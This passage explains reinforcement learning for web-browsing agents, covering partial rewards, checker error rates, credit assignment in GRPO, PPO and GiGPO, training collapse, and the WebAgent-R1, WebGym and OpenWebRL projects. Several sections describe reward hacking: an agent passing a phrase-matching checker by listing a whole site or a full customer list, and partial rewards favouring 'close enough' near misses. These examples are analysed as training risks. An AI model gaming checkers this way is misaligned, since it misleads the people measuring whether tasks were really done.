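Partial reward is most useful while full success is rare. If the best of the four attempts met only three requirements, all-or-nothing reward would be 0 for the whole group and provide no training signal. Partial reward would still be higher for the better purchases. Wang and colleagues suggest that high initial rewards, together with the model's knowledge of language, helped their training on WebShop succeed.

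Later in training, partial reward can favour an agent that never completes the task. Suppose a quick strategy always buys something that meets three of four requirements. A careful strategy compares products and gets everything right 60% of the time, but otherwise runs out of turns and earns nothing. The careful strategy averages 0.60 under either partial or all-or-nothing reward, while the quick one averages 0.75 under partial reward and 0 under all-or-nothing reward.

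WebShop's shift towards shorter attempts with fewer correct options fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because Yao and colleagues didn't train a matching agent with all-or-nothing reward. They describe the change as too little exploration and suggest an extra reward for exploring. Another possible remedy is to keep some partial credit but reserve most of the reward for full success. If the share of requirements met contributes at most 0.4 and full success adds 0.6, the quick strategy averages 0.30 and the careful one still averages 0.60.

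Near misses can also produce the same average reward as a mix of successes and failures. An agent averages 0.75 if every purchase meets three of four requirements, but also if three-quarters of its purchases are perfect and the rest score zero. *Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports average rewards of 0.72 to 0.80 on WebShop for models that don't reason at length. One of its prompts encourages near misses even before training, by telling the agent that buying something "close enough" within the action limit matters more than being strict about the description.

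Some researchers measure progress during an attempt as well as at the end. Gan and colleagues divided each task in WebArena-Lite, a selection of 165 WebArena tasks, into subgoals. If $P(t)$ is the fraction of subgoals complete after step $t$, the progress from step $t$ is $\Delta(t) = P(t) - P(t-1)$. This is negative when the agent undoes a subgoal it had completed, for example by overwriting a correct entry in a form.

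Gan and colleagues used this measure only for analysis, but it could also serve as a reward at each step. It would help with credit assignment, because the reward would arrive soon after the action that earned it. It wouldn't remove the incentive to settle for near misses. Without discounting, the rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta(t) = P(T) - P(0),$$

which depends only on how much of the task is complete at the start and at the end. Gan and colleagues also found that the first few actions often brought the largest gains, while later steps went more often to checking, recovery and repeated exploration. A reward for progress could therefore pay mostly for the easy opening of a task.

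### How often checkers are wrong

A checker can reject correct work or accept wrong work. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared official checkers' decisions with experts' labels for web agents' attempts on several benchmarks, including WebArena and WorkArena. The checkers accepted only 55.9% of the attempts that the experts considered successful. The experts considered 83.8% of the accepted attempts successful overall and 79.0% on WebArena, so about one in five acceptances there was wrong.

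The two kinds of error partly cancel out in a success rate. Suppose 300 of 1,000 attempts succeed. At the overall rates, the checker accepts about 168 of these and 32 of the failures, so it reports a success rate of 20% instead of 30%. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) analyzes the same benchmark and reports an average gap of 9.8 percentage points between success rates from rule-based checkers and from humans.

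Gan and colleagues found that such errors can also distort comparisons between agents. They ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on WebArena-Lite with different action limits, with and without written guides to the websites, and then reviewed every attempt the checker had rejected.

| Setting | Successes according to the checker | Successes after review |
|---|---|---|
| 15 actions | 49 | 58 |
| 15 actions, with guides | 49 | 61 |
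| 25 actions | 43 | 57 |
| 25 actions, with guides | 51 | 63 |

Without guides, raising the limit to 25 actions reduced the agent's successes by six in the checker's count, but the difference was only one after the review. At 15 actions, the guides added no successes in the checker's count but three after the review. Differences this small may be due to chance, but the checker's errors are as large as the effects the experiment was meant to measure. The wrongly rejected successes included correct answers in the wrong format and changes to a website that the checker didn't detect. Gan and colleagues reviewed only rejected attempts, so the true totals could be lower if the checker also accepted some failures.

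*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes how WebArena can accept wrong answers. If a checker only searches the answer for a phrase, an agent can pass by listing everything on the website. GPT-4 also makes mistakes as a judge, such as accepting a wrong total of 45 plus 8 minutes for a trip that combined walking and driving.

ServiceNow has since audited all 812 WebArena tasks and fixed ambiguous instructions and faulty checkers in a revised version, *WebArena Verified*. Agents now return their answers as structured data, and the checker treats "Jan" and "January" as the same month. In one example from the documentation, a task asks for information from a page, but the original checker could accept an agent that only opened the page. The new checker also requires the information. For tasks that change a website, the new checkers inspect the browser's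 recorded network traffic, so researchers can rescore old attempts without running the sites. The revision reduced wrong rejections by about 11% for the one agent tested.

A checker can also query the database directly. In *EntWorld*, Mo, Bai and colleagues (2026) generated 1,756 tasks for business software, along with database queries that verify the results. A query can establish whether a record exists regardless of how the page displays it, but it checks only the conditions written into it. If the flight-booking checker looked for the right reservation without counting all new reservations, it would accept an agent that bought two tickets.

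### Checker errors during training

If a checker's errors are random, they weaken the training signal but don't reverse it. Let $p$ be the agent's true success rate, $c$ the probability that the checker accepts a success, and $f$ the probability that it accepts a failure. The expected reward is

$$cp + f(1-p) = f + (c-f)p.$$

The expected reward still increases with $p$ as long as $c$ is greater than $f$. In the example with 1,000 attempts, $c$ is 0.559 and $f$ is 32/700, or about 0.046. The slope, $c - f$, is therefore about 0.51, so an improvement in the agent's true success rate raises the expected reward about half as much as it would with a perfect checker.

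Individual updates can still go the wrong way. If two of four attempts succeed and the checker rejects one of them, GRPO gives that success the same negative advantage as the two failures. False acceptances matter more when success is rare. With the same error rates and only 20 real successes in 1,000 attempts, the checker would accept about 11 successes and 45 failures. If a developer collected the accepted attempts as demonstrations for imitation, four-fifths of them would be failures.

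Systematic errors are worse, because the agent can adapt to them during training. Some adaptation is harmless, as when the forum checker always rejects "New York City" and the agent learns to write "NYC" as the instruction does. But a systematic false acceptance can lead to reward hacking. In the task about the customer's phone number, the agent could pass by copying the entire customer list into its answer, because the list contains the right name and email address.

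An ordinary agent may never include the whole list, so the flaw may not affect its measured score. But if an agent does so even once during training, that attempt earns full reward, and the next update makes the behaviour more likely. An audit of the original agent's attempts can therefore underestimate how often the checker will be wrong about the trained agent.

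## WebAgent-R1: learning from one reward at the end of many turns

WebArena's checkers return a single 1 or 0 at the end of an attempt, after the agent may have clicked and typed a dozen times. Training has to turn that number into a change in the probability of each action. *WEBAGENT-R1* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2025) does this in about the simplest way possible, by applying GRPO to whole browser episodes and giving every turn in an attempt the same credit. This worked well for the small models in the paper, but it doesn't distinguish good actions from bad ones within the same attempt, which a good deal of later research tries to do.

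### The gradient for a trajectory

For a browser episode, the thing that earns the reward is the whole trajectory $\tau$. The objective is the expected reward over all trajectories that could occur,

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{\tau} p_\theta(\tau)\, R(\tau),$$

where $p_\theta(\tau)$ is the probability that the policy and the environment together produce $\tau$. As with single answers, the identity $\nabla_\theta p_\theta = p_\theta \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$ turns the gradient into an average over the model's own attempts:

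$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)\right].$$

The probability of a trajectory is a product of policy terms and environment terms, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log p_\theta(\tau) = \log \rho(s_0)\,O(o_0 \mid s_0) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid H_t) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \log P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\,O(o_{t+1} \mid s_{t+1}, a_t).$$

Only the middle sum contains $\theta$. An airline's server responds to a request in the same way whatever the model's parameters are, so the gradients of the other terms are zero. What remains is

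$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau) \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \sum_{k=1}^{|a_t|} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{t,k} \mid H_t, a_{t,<k})\right],$$

where $a_{t,k}$ is the $k$-th token that the model writes at turn $t$, including its reasoning. With $T = 1$ this is the formula for a single answer. The transition probabilities still matter, because they determine which trajectories occur.

The gradient formula has no terms for page tokens, but a training program written for single answers would adjust the probability of everything after the prompt, including the pages. A program for training web agents therefore multiplies each token's contribution to the gradient by a mask, which is 1 if the model wrote the token and 0 if the environment did. Without the mask, a successful flight booking would also train the model to write confirmation pages, which would not make it better at clicking.

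Even with masking, every action depends on the pages, which are part of $H_t$, so training the model's actions can still change how it processes a page.

### How WebAgent-R1 trains

Wei and colleagues trained two models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.1-8B, with 3 and 8 billion parameters. The models read pages as HTML, without screenshots, and write a short piece of reasoning and one action per turn. Training has five parts:

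1. **Imitation.** The model learns from 9,460 recorded trajectories on the WebArena sites. Hand-written scripts produced them, so nobody had to demonstrate each task by hand.
2. **Parallel attempts.** For each training task, the software opens several browsers at the same starting page. The current model works in each one independently.
3. **Compressed history.** When a new page arrives, the software replaces the previous one with a short placeholder but keeps every past action. At turn 8, the model sees seven actions and one full page.
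4. **Reward.** The only reward is the 1 or 0 from WebArena's own checker.
5. **Update.** GRPO compares the attempts at each task and adjusts the model. The next attempts come from the updated model.

Compression complicates the update slightly, because the probability of an action depends on the model's input. The program has to compute that probability from the shortened history the model was given at that turn, not from the full record. Wei and colleagues therefore adjust the masks as the history changes.

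WebAgent-R1 gives a practical reason for always collecting new attempts. Suppose an agent has to log out of an account and later edit the user's profile. If its training data comes from an older version that never logged out, the data contains no examples of logging back in.

The parallel browsers have separate cookies but may share websites. *WEBSERV* (2025), which presents a web environment for large-scale training, criticizes WebAgent-R1 for letting several agents use one server, because they can interfere with each other. For example, two attempts at the same forum task would write to the same forum, and a checker that opens the newest post could score one attempt on the other's work. The attempts in a GRPO group would then not be fully comparable.

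### The same credit for every turn

Apart from clipping and a small penalty for drifting from the starting model, the objective for $G$ attempts is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i} A_i \left(\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t} \bar{w}_{i,t}\right).$$

Here $T_i$ is the number of turns in attempt $i$, and $\bar{w}_{i,t}$ is the ratio of the new to the old token probability, averaged over the tokens the model wrote at turn $t$. The advantage $A_i$ has no turn index, so it is the same throughout the attempt.

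One WebArena task asks for the three best-selling products of January 2023, which the agent can find in the shop's administration pages. Here are four invented attempts:

| Attempt | What the agent does | Reward | Advantage of every turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens "Reports", opens "Orders" by mistake, goes back, opens "Bestsellers", sets the dates, gives the right answer | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | Opens "Reports", opens "Bestsellers", sets January 2022, gives the wrong answer | 0 | −0.58 |
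| 3 | Copies product names from the dashboard | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | Opens "Reports", then looks through single orders until it runs out of turns | 0 | −0.58 |

In attempt 1, opening "Orders" gets the same +1.73 as opening "Bestsellers". In attempt 2, only the year was wrong, but the two correct clicks before it also get −0.58.

Such errors tend to cancel out over many attempts, as they do for the tokens of a single answer. The click on "Reports" appears in one success and two failures, and its advantages add up to about +0.58. The mistaken click on "Orders" appears only in the success, so nothing offsets its +1.73 until the same click appears in a failed attempt.

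This can take a long time, though. If one choice raises the chance of success from 20% to 30%, it takes about 150 attempts with each option before the difference in average reward is twice its standard error. An episode may contain dozens of such choices, and each adds noise to the estimates for the others.

### Dividing by the number of turns

The factor $1/T_i$ in the objective gives every attempt the same total weight, however long it is. The weight of a single turn therefore depends on the length of the attempt:

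| Attempt | Turns | Weight per turn with the division | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 5 | +0.35 | +1.73 |
| Success | 20 | +0.09 | +1.73 |
| Failure | 5 | −0.12 | −0.58 |
| Failure | 20 | −0.03 | −0.58 |

The division favours short attempts among successes, which seems reasonable, but it also favours long attempts among failures. An agent that clicks the same dead button for 20 turns gets a weaker penalty per click than one that fails after five. The division also gives less weight to each turn in longer tasks. If a task needs 20 turns, each turn of a success gets a quarter of the weight it would have in a five-turn task.

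*OpenWebRL*, which trains agents on live websites, drops the division by $T$ because it weakens the signal from harder tasks that need more steps. This also brings the objective closer to the gradient derived above, which contains no $1/T$. However, a long, aimless failure now has a large influence on the update. OpenWebRL still divides by the number of tokens within each turn, so a turn with a page of reasoning counts no more than one with only a click.

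### Results on WebArena-Lite

Wei and colleagues trained on 647 WebArena tasks and tested on the other 165, which people had checked by hand. These are the success rates in percent:

| | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.1 | 8.5 |
| Imitation | 20.0 | 20.6 |
| WebRL | not tested | 42.4 |
| WebAgent-R1 | 33.9 | 44.8 |

OpenAI's o3, which had no special training for these sites, scored 39.4% on the same tests, and GPT-4o scored 13.9%. Such comparisons depend heavily on the setup. GPT-5.5, a much later model, scored only about 30% by the checker's count when Gan and colleagues limited it to 15 actions.

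The gains were uneven across websites. Reinforcement learning raised the smaller model's success rate on GitLab from 16.7% to 53.3%, left it unchanged on the map, and lowered it on the forum from 42.1% to 26.3%. The forum percentages are consistent with a set of 19 tasks, in which case the drop is three tasks.

Wei and colleagues also found that when they told OpenAI's o4-mini to reason before each action, its success rate rose from 15.9% to 36.9%. A model that reasons harder about a multiplication writes a longer answer. Here, o4-mini's responses stayed about the same length, at 57 tokens instead of 56, but it visited more pages, taking ten turns per task instead of five.

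### WebRL and its self-generated tasks

GRPO learns only from groups of attempts that contain both successes and failures. If the agent solves a task 2% of the time, only 15% of groups of eight attempts contain both, compared with 99% if it solves the task half the time. A fixed list of tasks may have few at the right level of difficulty, and which ones those are changes as the agent improves. WebRL, which Qi, Liu and colleagues published in 2024, addresses this problem, while WebAgent-R1 does not.

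WebRL therefore has a curriculum that grows during training. According to *WEBSERV*, WebRL's agents generate new tasks from their earlier attempts. Nobody has written checkers for these new tasks, so WebRL trains another model to judge success. It also stores past attempts to learn from. WebAgent-R1 instead uses a fixed set of tasks with existing checkers and learns only from new attempts.

I would put little weight on WebAgent-R1's lead over WebRL, 44.8% to 42.4%, as evidence for the simpler method. On 165 tasks, those scores correspond to 74 and 70 successes. More importantly, Wei and colleagues started the reinforcement learning of their 8-billion-parameter model from WebRL's "publicly released checkpoint", because WebRL had used additional data generated by GPT-4. If that checkpoint was the finished WebRL model, their own training added only 2.4 percentage points. The smaller model's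 rise from 20.0% to 33.9% is better evidence because it didn't depend on WebRL.

### With less imitation, and with more

Wei and colleagues also tried skipping imitation. Without it, the 3-billion-parameter model started at 6.1% and got slightly worse during reinforcement learning. It often wrote incomplete actions, such as a command to type with no text, so it rarely earned a reward. The failure probably had more to do with the starting model than with the method, because OpenWebRL improved a newer model without any imitation.

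When the demonstrations included long explanations by a stronger reasoning model, WebAgent-R1 scored 24.5% after imitation alone, compared with 20.0% for the plain version. But after reinforcement learning it reached only 30.3%, compared with 33.9%. Wei and colleagues suspect that the model had picked up rigid patterns of reasoning and explored less. OpenWebRL reports a similar result, in which a model that had imitated about 1,900 demonstrations ended up performing worse than one that had imitated 412.

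### A value estimate for each turn

One way to divide the credit is to estimate how well the attempt is going after each turn. The value $V(H_t)$ is the expected future reward given the history so far. With a reward of 1 or 0 at the end and no discounting, it is simply the chance of success. A turn then earns the change in that chance. Here is the successful attempt at the bestseller task again, with invented values:

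| Action | Value before | Value after | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open "Reports" | 0.25 | 0.35 | +0.10 |
| Open "Orders" | 0.35 | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| Go back | 0.30 | 0.35 | +0.05 |
| Open "Bestsellers" | 0.35 | 0.50 | +0.15 |
| Set the dates | 0.50 | 0.85 | +0.35 |
| Give the answer | 0.85 | 1, the reward | +0.15 |

The credits add up to 0.75, which is the reward minus the value at the start. The mistaken click now gets a small penalty even though the attempt succeeded.

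Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024), in *ArCHer*, built a training method on this idea with two levels. At the upper level, an action is a complete response, such as a search for a black queen-sized bed. One model learns $V(s)$ and another learns $Q(s, a)$, the expected future reward after a particular response. Each learns from the other's estimates:

$$Q(s_t, a_t) \leftarrow r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}), \qquad V(s_t) \leftarrow \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[Q(s_t, a)\right].$$

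At the lower level, an action is a token. REINFORCE trains the policy as if each turn were a single-answer problem, with the response's advantage, $Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_t)$, as its reward. This is the same method used for single-turn training, except that a learned estimate of the long-term consequences replaces the checker.

The upper level learns from single turns, each paired with the page that followed, so it can reuse turns from old attempts. Zhou and colleagues report that ArCHer needed about a hundredth as many samples as methods such as PPO that use only fresh attempts. This helps when collecting each sample means waiting for a slow website, but computation doesn't fall by the same factor because ArCHer also has to train the extra models.

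Turn-PPO, by Li and colleagues, keeps PPO's usual second network, the critic, but uses it to estimate one value per turn instead of one per token. The critic estimates this value after processing the whole page. Li and colleagues argue that per-token values are harder to learn in a browser because most steps add one token to the text, but some add an entire page.

The advantage of a turn also takes later turns into account:

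$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(H_{t+1}) - V(H_t), \qquad A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda A_{t+1}.$$

With $\lambda = 0$, the credit for a turn is only the immediate change in value, as in the table above, so any error in the critic directly affects it. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 1$, the credit is the final reward minus the value before the turn. This estimate relies less on the critic but is noisier. Li and colleagues found that $\lambda = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 0.99$ worked well. Token-level PPO can't use such settings because the discount would apply at every token. Over six turns, a discount of 0.99 per turn leaves the first turn with 95% of the final reward. If those turns contain 2,000 tokens, the same discount per token leaves the first token with about two billionths of it.

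Li and colleagues compared the methods on WebShop and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes and can get them permanently stuck. The table shows average rewards, which are on different scales in the two environments.

| Environment | Model | GRPO | PPO per token | PPO per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B, no reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
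| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B, with reasoning | crashed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban | Qwen2.5-3B | crashed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban | Qwen2.5-7B | crashed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

On WebShop, values per turn added only 0.01 to 0.03 over values per token. The gains on Sokoban were much larger, perhaps because a single bad push can ruin an attempt there. Li and colleagues tried to prevent GRPO's crashes by removing the division by the standard deviation, removing the penalty for drift and using more varied tasks, but none of these worked. They conclude that GRPO has a fundamental limitation in multi-turn settings. That goes too far, because WebAgent-R1 and OpenWebRL both trained successfully with it, but it does seem the more fragile choice.

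The critic needed a learning rate five to ten times that of the policy, and small changes to either rate could make training fail.

### Comparing actions from the same page

*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces GiGPO, a method that assigns credit to single turns without a critic. Attempts at the same task often pass through the same page, especially when the agent keeps returning to pages it has already visited. GiGPO finds these pages in the finished attempts and compares the actions the agent took from each one.

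Their example is a page of search results in WebShop. In one attempt, the agent opens the second item, which is wrong, returns to the results, opens the first item and buys it successfully. In another, it clicks "Next page" and eventually fails. That makes three actions from the same page. For each, GiGPO calculates the discounted reward that followed. Suppose that $\gamma = 0.95$, and that the purchase comes three turns after the wrong item and one turn after the right one:

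| Action from the results page | Discounted reward | Difference from the average |
|---|---|---|
| Open the first item | 0.95 | +0.35 |
| Open the second item | 0.86 | +0.25 |
| Click "Next page" | 0 | −0.60 |

The two items are ranked correctly, but the wrong one still gets positive credit because the agent recovered from the mistake. The ranking depends entirely on the discount, without which both items would have a reward of 1.

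GiGPO then adds this comparison to the ordinary one between whole attempts. As *State2State* (2026) writes it, the total advantage of an action is

$$A(a_t) = A^E(\tau) + \omega A^S(a_t),$$

where $A^E$ is GRPO's advantage for the attempt, $A^S$ is the advantage among actions from the same page, and $\omega$ sets the balance. Feng and colleagues report gains over GRPO of more than 9% on WebShop and more than 12% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a simulated home. The extra calculation took less than 0.002% of the training time, because GiGPO reuses attempts that GRPO needs anyway.

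The method needs pages that recur, and WebShop supplies them reliably because its search results never change. On a live site, a new advertisement could make two visits to the same page look different. *STAPO* (2026) matches structured observations exactly and free text by similarity. Looser matching finds more comparisons but risks grouping pages that require different actions. Even exact matching compares only what the agent sees, so GiGPO would group two identical payment time-out pages even if the bank had charged the card in only one case.

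GiGPO may also lack useful comparisons at the decisive points of an attempt, where *TreeHCA* (2026) notes that alternative actions can be rare. If every attempt at a task fails, all the rewards are zero and GiGPO has no differences to compare at either level.

### Finding the turn that mattered

Several methods from 2026 look for the decisive turns directly. *RMSWeb* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) pairs a successful attempt with a failed or roundabout one at the same task. It works backward from the end to find the last point where the two took different actions on comparable pages. It keeps the page and the action from the successful attempt, which gave about 4,500 training examples. In the bestseller task, this point could be the form where one attempt entered 2023 and the other 2022.

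The model then trains on these decisions one at a time, without a browser. An action earns 1 if it matches the successful one, 0.7 if it is essentially right, 0.3 if it is the right type of action with the wrong details, and 0 otherwise. This brings back a problem with GRPO, which gives rewards of 0.3, 0, 0 and 0 the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0. The best of four wrong actions would therefore get an advantage of +1.73. To avoid this, Liu and colleagues use the comparison only if at least one action in the group is good enough. For some of the groups they reject, they train the model to imitate the correct action instead.

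On three benchmarks of live websites, this method improved on imitation by 2.4 to 7.0 percentage points for a model with 8 billion parameters and by 1.2 to 7.7 points for one with 32 billion. It avoids the long wait for a reward by turning each decision into a single-turn problem, but it can do this only for tasks that some agent has already completed.

*TRACE* (2026) estimates a credit for every turn of a search. In one example, the agent had to find the price of a training course and then count the Canadian workshops that cost more. The answer was two, but the agent answered zero. GRPO would have given all eight turns the same negative advantage, but *TRACE* gave five of them positive credit, with the highest going to the first (+2.00) and the sixth (+1.98). The fourth, seventh and eighth turns received −2.46, −3.48 and −1.03.

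In *SEED* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the model reads the full record of an attempt in hindsight and writes a short lesson, such as a workflow to reuse or a mistake to avoid. The software adds the lesson to the context at each turn and recalculates the probability of the tokens that the model originally wrote. If the lesson makes a token more likely, that token gets a larger weight in an extra training term. After attempt 2 at the bestseller task, a lesson such as "open the Bestsellers report and check the year" should make the click on "Bestsellers" more likely and "2022" less likely. The agent doesn't need the lessons after training. The method's weak point is that the model has to recognize its own mistakes.

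### How training collapses

Poor credit assignment can slow learning and also cause a model to collapse into stock reasoning. Wang and colleagues saw this collapse in RAGEN and called it the "Echo Trap". A phrase that happens to occur in successful attempts becomes more likely, so it appears in more of the next attempts, and the model gradually stops trying anything else.

The spread of rewards among attempts at the same task often shrank before the average reward fell. On Frozen Lake, a game in which the player crosses slippery ice, the spread dropped sharply at step 40 of PPO training and the average reward collapsed at step 90. The spread also shrinks when an agent succeeds every time, so a shrinking spread doesn't prove that training is failing. Sudden jumps in gradient size were a worse sign, and training rarely recovered after them.

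Wang and colleagues' main remedy is to train only on the tasks with the widest spread of rewards. When they kept the top 75% of tasks on Frozen Lake, PPO training stayed stable for 140 steps instead of 100. When they kept half, training didn't collapse at all. The filtering helped GRPO less.

A critic delayed the collapse on some tasks but not all. PPO lasted longer than GRPO on Sokoban, but GRPO was more stable on Frozen Lake. Wang and colleagues think this is because the slippery ice makes values hard to estimate. Live websites are unpredictable too, so a critic that works well on WebShop might not do as well there.

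The models also reasoned less as training went on. On Sokoban, their average reasoning length fell from 307 tokens to 90 over 200 steps. A lucky guess can earn the same final reward as sound reasoning, and some attempts earned high rewards with reasoning that didn't match the state of the game. But these models had only half a billion parameters and played simple games. In WebAgent-R1, responses grew longer early in training and then levelled off.

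### How much imitation to pay for

Imitation uses demonstrations from a large model, which take a lot of compute to generate. Reinforcement learning uses the small model's own attempts, which take little compute but mostly fail. Vattikonda and colleagues measured this trade-off by saving copies of their 8-billion-parameter model at regular points during imitation and starting reinforcement learning from each. In the compute for demonstrations, they included the large model's failed attempts, which they discarded.

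On MiniWoB++, imitation alone reached its best result after about 11 exaFLOPs, or 11 billion billion arithmetic operations. Switching to reinforcement learning partway through matched that result with about 6 exaFLOPs, or 55% of the computation. Switching early, but not at the very start, worked best.

The total leaves out the search for good settings, for which Vattikonda and colleagues ran 1,370 configurations. Many of the best settings depended on how much imitation training the model had already had. Choosing tasks of medium difficulty helped a model with no imitation training but held back one that had some, possibly because the selection made it concentrate too much on hard tasks. WebRL's curriculum differs by creating new tasks, so this result isn't direct evidence against it.

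The best discount factor also fell, from above 0.9 with little or no imitation to around 0.5 with a lot. At 0.5, the first action of a five-turn task gets one-sixteenth of the final reward, which may be enough on MiniWoB++, where a good attempt takes two to five steps. In a 20-turn task, it would get about two millionths.

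## OpenWebRL: learning on live websites

WebAgent-R1 trained on websites that its developers could host themselves, with a checker to score each result. An agent for the open web will encounter sites its developers don't control, and two projects from 2026 trained on such sites. *WebGym*, from January, combines a very large set of tasks with a very simple training rule. *OpenWebRL*, from June, uses a small fraction of those tasks and tests which parts of the training matter.

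### What changes on a live website

A live site changes during training. WebGym gives the example of an online shop whose home page may show different products on each visit, so the same clicks can lead to different places. The decision process's transition function $P$ therefore depends on the date as well as on the state and action. The developers also can't reset the site. OpenWebRL gives each attempt a fresh, isolated browser, which clears old cookies and tabs, but the site's database keeps any changes earlier visitors made.

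GRPO compares attempts as if they had all run under the same conditions. Suppose an agent would complete a task in all five of its attempts, but the site's bot detection blocks two of them. The rewards are then 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, and every action in the blocked attempts gets an advantage of −1.22, although the agent did nothing wrong. To limit such penalties, OpenWebRL's software retries failed page loads, records why each attempt ended and can leave infrastructure failures out of the update. It can also blacklist sites that repeatedly fail to load.

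These measures don't catch every problem. The researchers examined 100 failed attempts by the finished agent and attributed 51 to blocked access or other trouble with the environment. Another 27 came from mistakes in reasoning or in keeping track of the user's conditions, 13 from misread screens and misplaced clicks, and 9 from badly defined tasks or wrong judgments.

Live pages are also slow. In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues trained search agents on a local collection of pages, which cut the search time per attempt from 186 seconds to 0.8 seconds. These agents did as well on the live web as agents trained there.

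Finally, a live site has no built-in way to check whether a task succeeded. An airline won't let a training program query its reservations, and the right answer to a question about prices may change overnight. Both projects therefore use a judge model, which classifies each attempt as a success or failure based on a record of it.

### WebGym and learning from successes

WebGym combines ten earlier collections into a training set of 292,092 tasks on 127,645 websites. The 20 most common sites account for about half of the tasks, and many sites have only a few.

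For each task, GPT-4o wrote a rubric that lists the facts a successful attempt has to get right, sorted into groups. A task's difficulty is the number of facts in its rubric. One task is to find an upcoming piano concert in the US or Canada by a prize winner of the Chopin Competition. Its rubric has two facts about the concert's eligibility, three about the pianist and four about the details of the event, so its difficulty is nine.

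WebGym also makes easier versions of hard tasks by dropping whole groups of facts. Each version must keep at least one group with three or more facts, so the concert task yields five easier tasks, with difficulties from three to seven. An agent that never completes the full task may still identify the pianist, which gives it some reward to learn from.

The training rule is among the simplest in reinforcement learning. The agent attempts tasks, and the model learns to imitate the attempts that succeeded. *OpenWebRL* classes this as filtered behaviour cloning. It is also REINFORCE without a baseline, so failed attempts contribute nothing to training.

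OpenWebRL trained Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters that processes both images and text. On a test of 1,167 tasks, each from a different website, training raised its success rate from 26.2% to 42.9%. Agents based on GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking reached 27.1% and 29.8%. None of the test sites appeared in training, so the agent couldn't have improved by memorizing their layouts. This makes the result stronger evidence of general skill than a test on familiar sites would be.

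WebGym's browsers work independently, so a slow page delays only one attempt. The system collects 1,800 attempts, averaging 13.2 steps each, in half an hour on 128 CPUs and 24 GPUs. That is four to five times as fast as a system in which the browsers wait for each other at every step.

When tasks vary in difficulty, an agent that learns only from its successes learns mostly from the easier tasks. Suppose a batch contains ten tasks that the agent solves 90% of the time and ten that it solves 10% of the time, with five attempts at each. On average, it will succeed 45 times on the easy tasks and 5 times on the hard ones, so 90% of the successes it imitates come from tasks it could already do. GRPO gives rare successes more weight. One success in five attempts gets an advantage of +2, while four successes in five get +0.5 each.

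OpenWebRL tested both methods on the same imitation-trained model. When the model learned only from successes, its success rate in evaluation declined steadily and ended below 30%. With GRPO, it rose to more than 50%. Only the GRPO version filtered its tasks, however, so learning from failures may not explain the whole difference. WebGym's gain of nearly 17 points suggests that learning only from successes can work, at least with a different model and far more tasks.

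### What the OpenWebRL agent sees and does

OpenWebRL's main agent is smaller, with 4 billion parameters. At each turn it receives a screenshot, the page's address, a list of open tabs and a short text report on what its last actions did. It has 13 tools:

| Purpose | Tools |
|---|---|
| Pointer | Click, hover, drag |
| Keyboard | Type text, press keys |
| Page | Scroll, open an address, go back, wait |
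| Tabs | Open, switch, close |
| Ending the attempt | Give the final answer |

Each response contains some reasoning and then one or more tool calls. To search for a flight, the agent can click the search box, type a query and press Enter in a single turn, which saves two rounds of waiting for the page and the model. But it chooses the second and third actions before it sees what the first one did. If a cookie notice pops up after the click, the text may not reach the search box.

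The text report helps with this. The software compares the browser before and after every action and describes the difference. It might report that a click on "Search" opened a new page, or that a click had no visible effect. It also reports when the agent types a city into a field and the site changes the entry to "New York, NY", or when the agent scrolls but the page doesn't move.

To save context, the agent keeps only the latest screenshot, but it keeps every earlier report and everything it has written, including its reasoning.

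### From 292,000 tasks to 412 demonstrations

OpenWebRL started with WebGym's tasks and discarded nearly all of them. It removed tasks that overlapped with the test benchmarks, the easier versions that WebGym had made from harder tasks, and tasks on obscure or unstable sites. It also removed near-duplicates, using a model that measures how similar two texts are. A loose threshold left 15,601 tasks for collecting demonstrations, and a stricter one left about 2,200 for reinforcement learning.

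The demonstrations came from a much larger model in the same family, Qwen3-VL-235B, which attempted each of the 15,601 tasks four times. GPT-4.1 picked out the successes. The researchers then narrowed these to 412 demonstrations on 70 sites by concentrating on popular websites, keeping the shortest success for each task and limiting the number of tasks per site.

In each iteration of reinforcement learning, the agent makes five attempts at each task. If all five get the same reward, the software discards the group, since GRPO would learn nothing from it. The agent carries on until it has 48 groups with mixed rewards. The chance that a group is usable depends on how often the agent solves the task:

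| Success rate on the task | Chance of a usable group |
|---|---|
| 2% | 10% |
| 10% | 41% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 41% |

The filter concentrates training on tasks of medium difficulty, and the selection adjusts automatically as the agent improves. WebRL pursued the same goal by generating new tasks. On live sites, the filter also drops tasks where the website blocks every attempt. Without the filter, the number of useful groups varied from one iteration to the next and training was less stable.

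The drawback is that much of the browsing is wasted. The researchers collected about 54,000 attempts, but 90 iterations with 48 groups of five attempts use only 21,600. Adding the 50 iterations from the later, longer stage of training would bring the total to 33,600. The main run took about 300 GPU-hours on Nvidia B200s.

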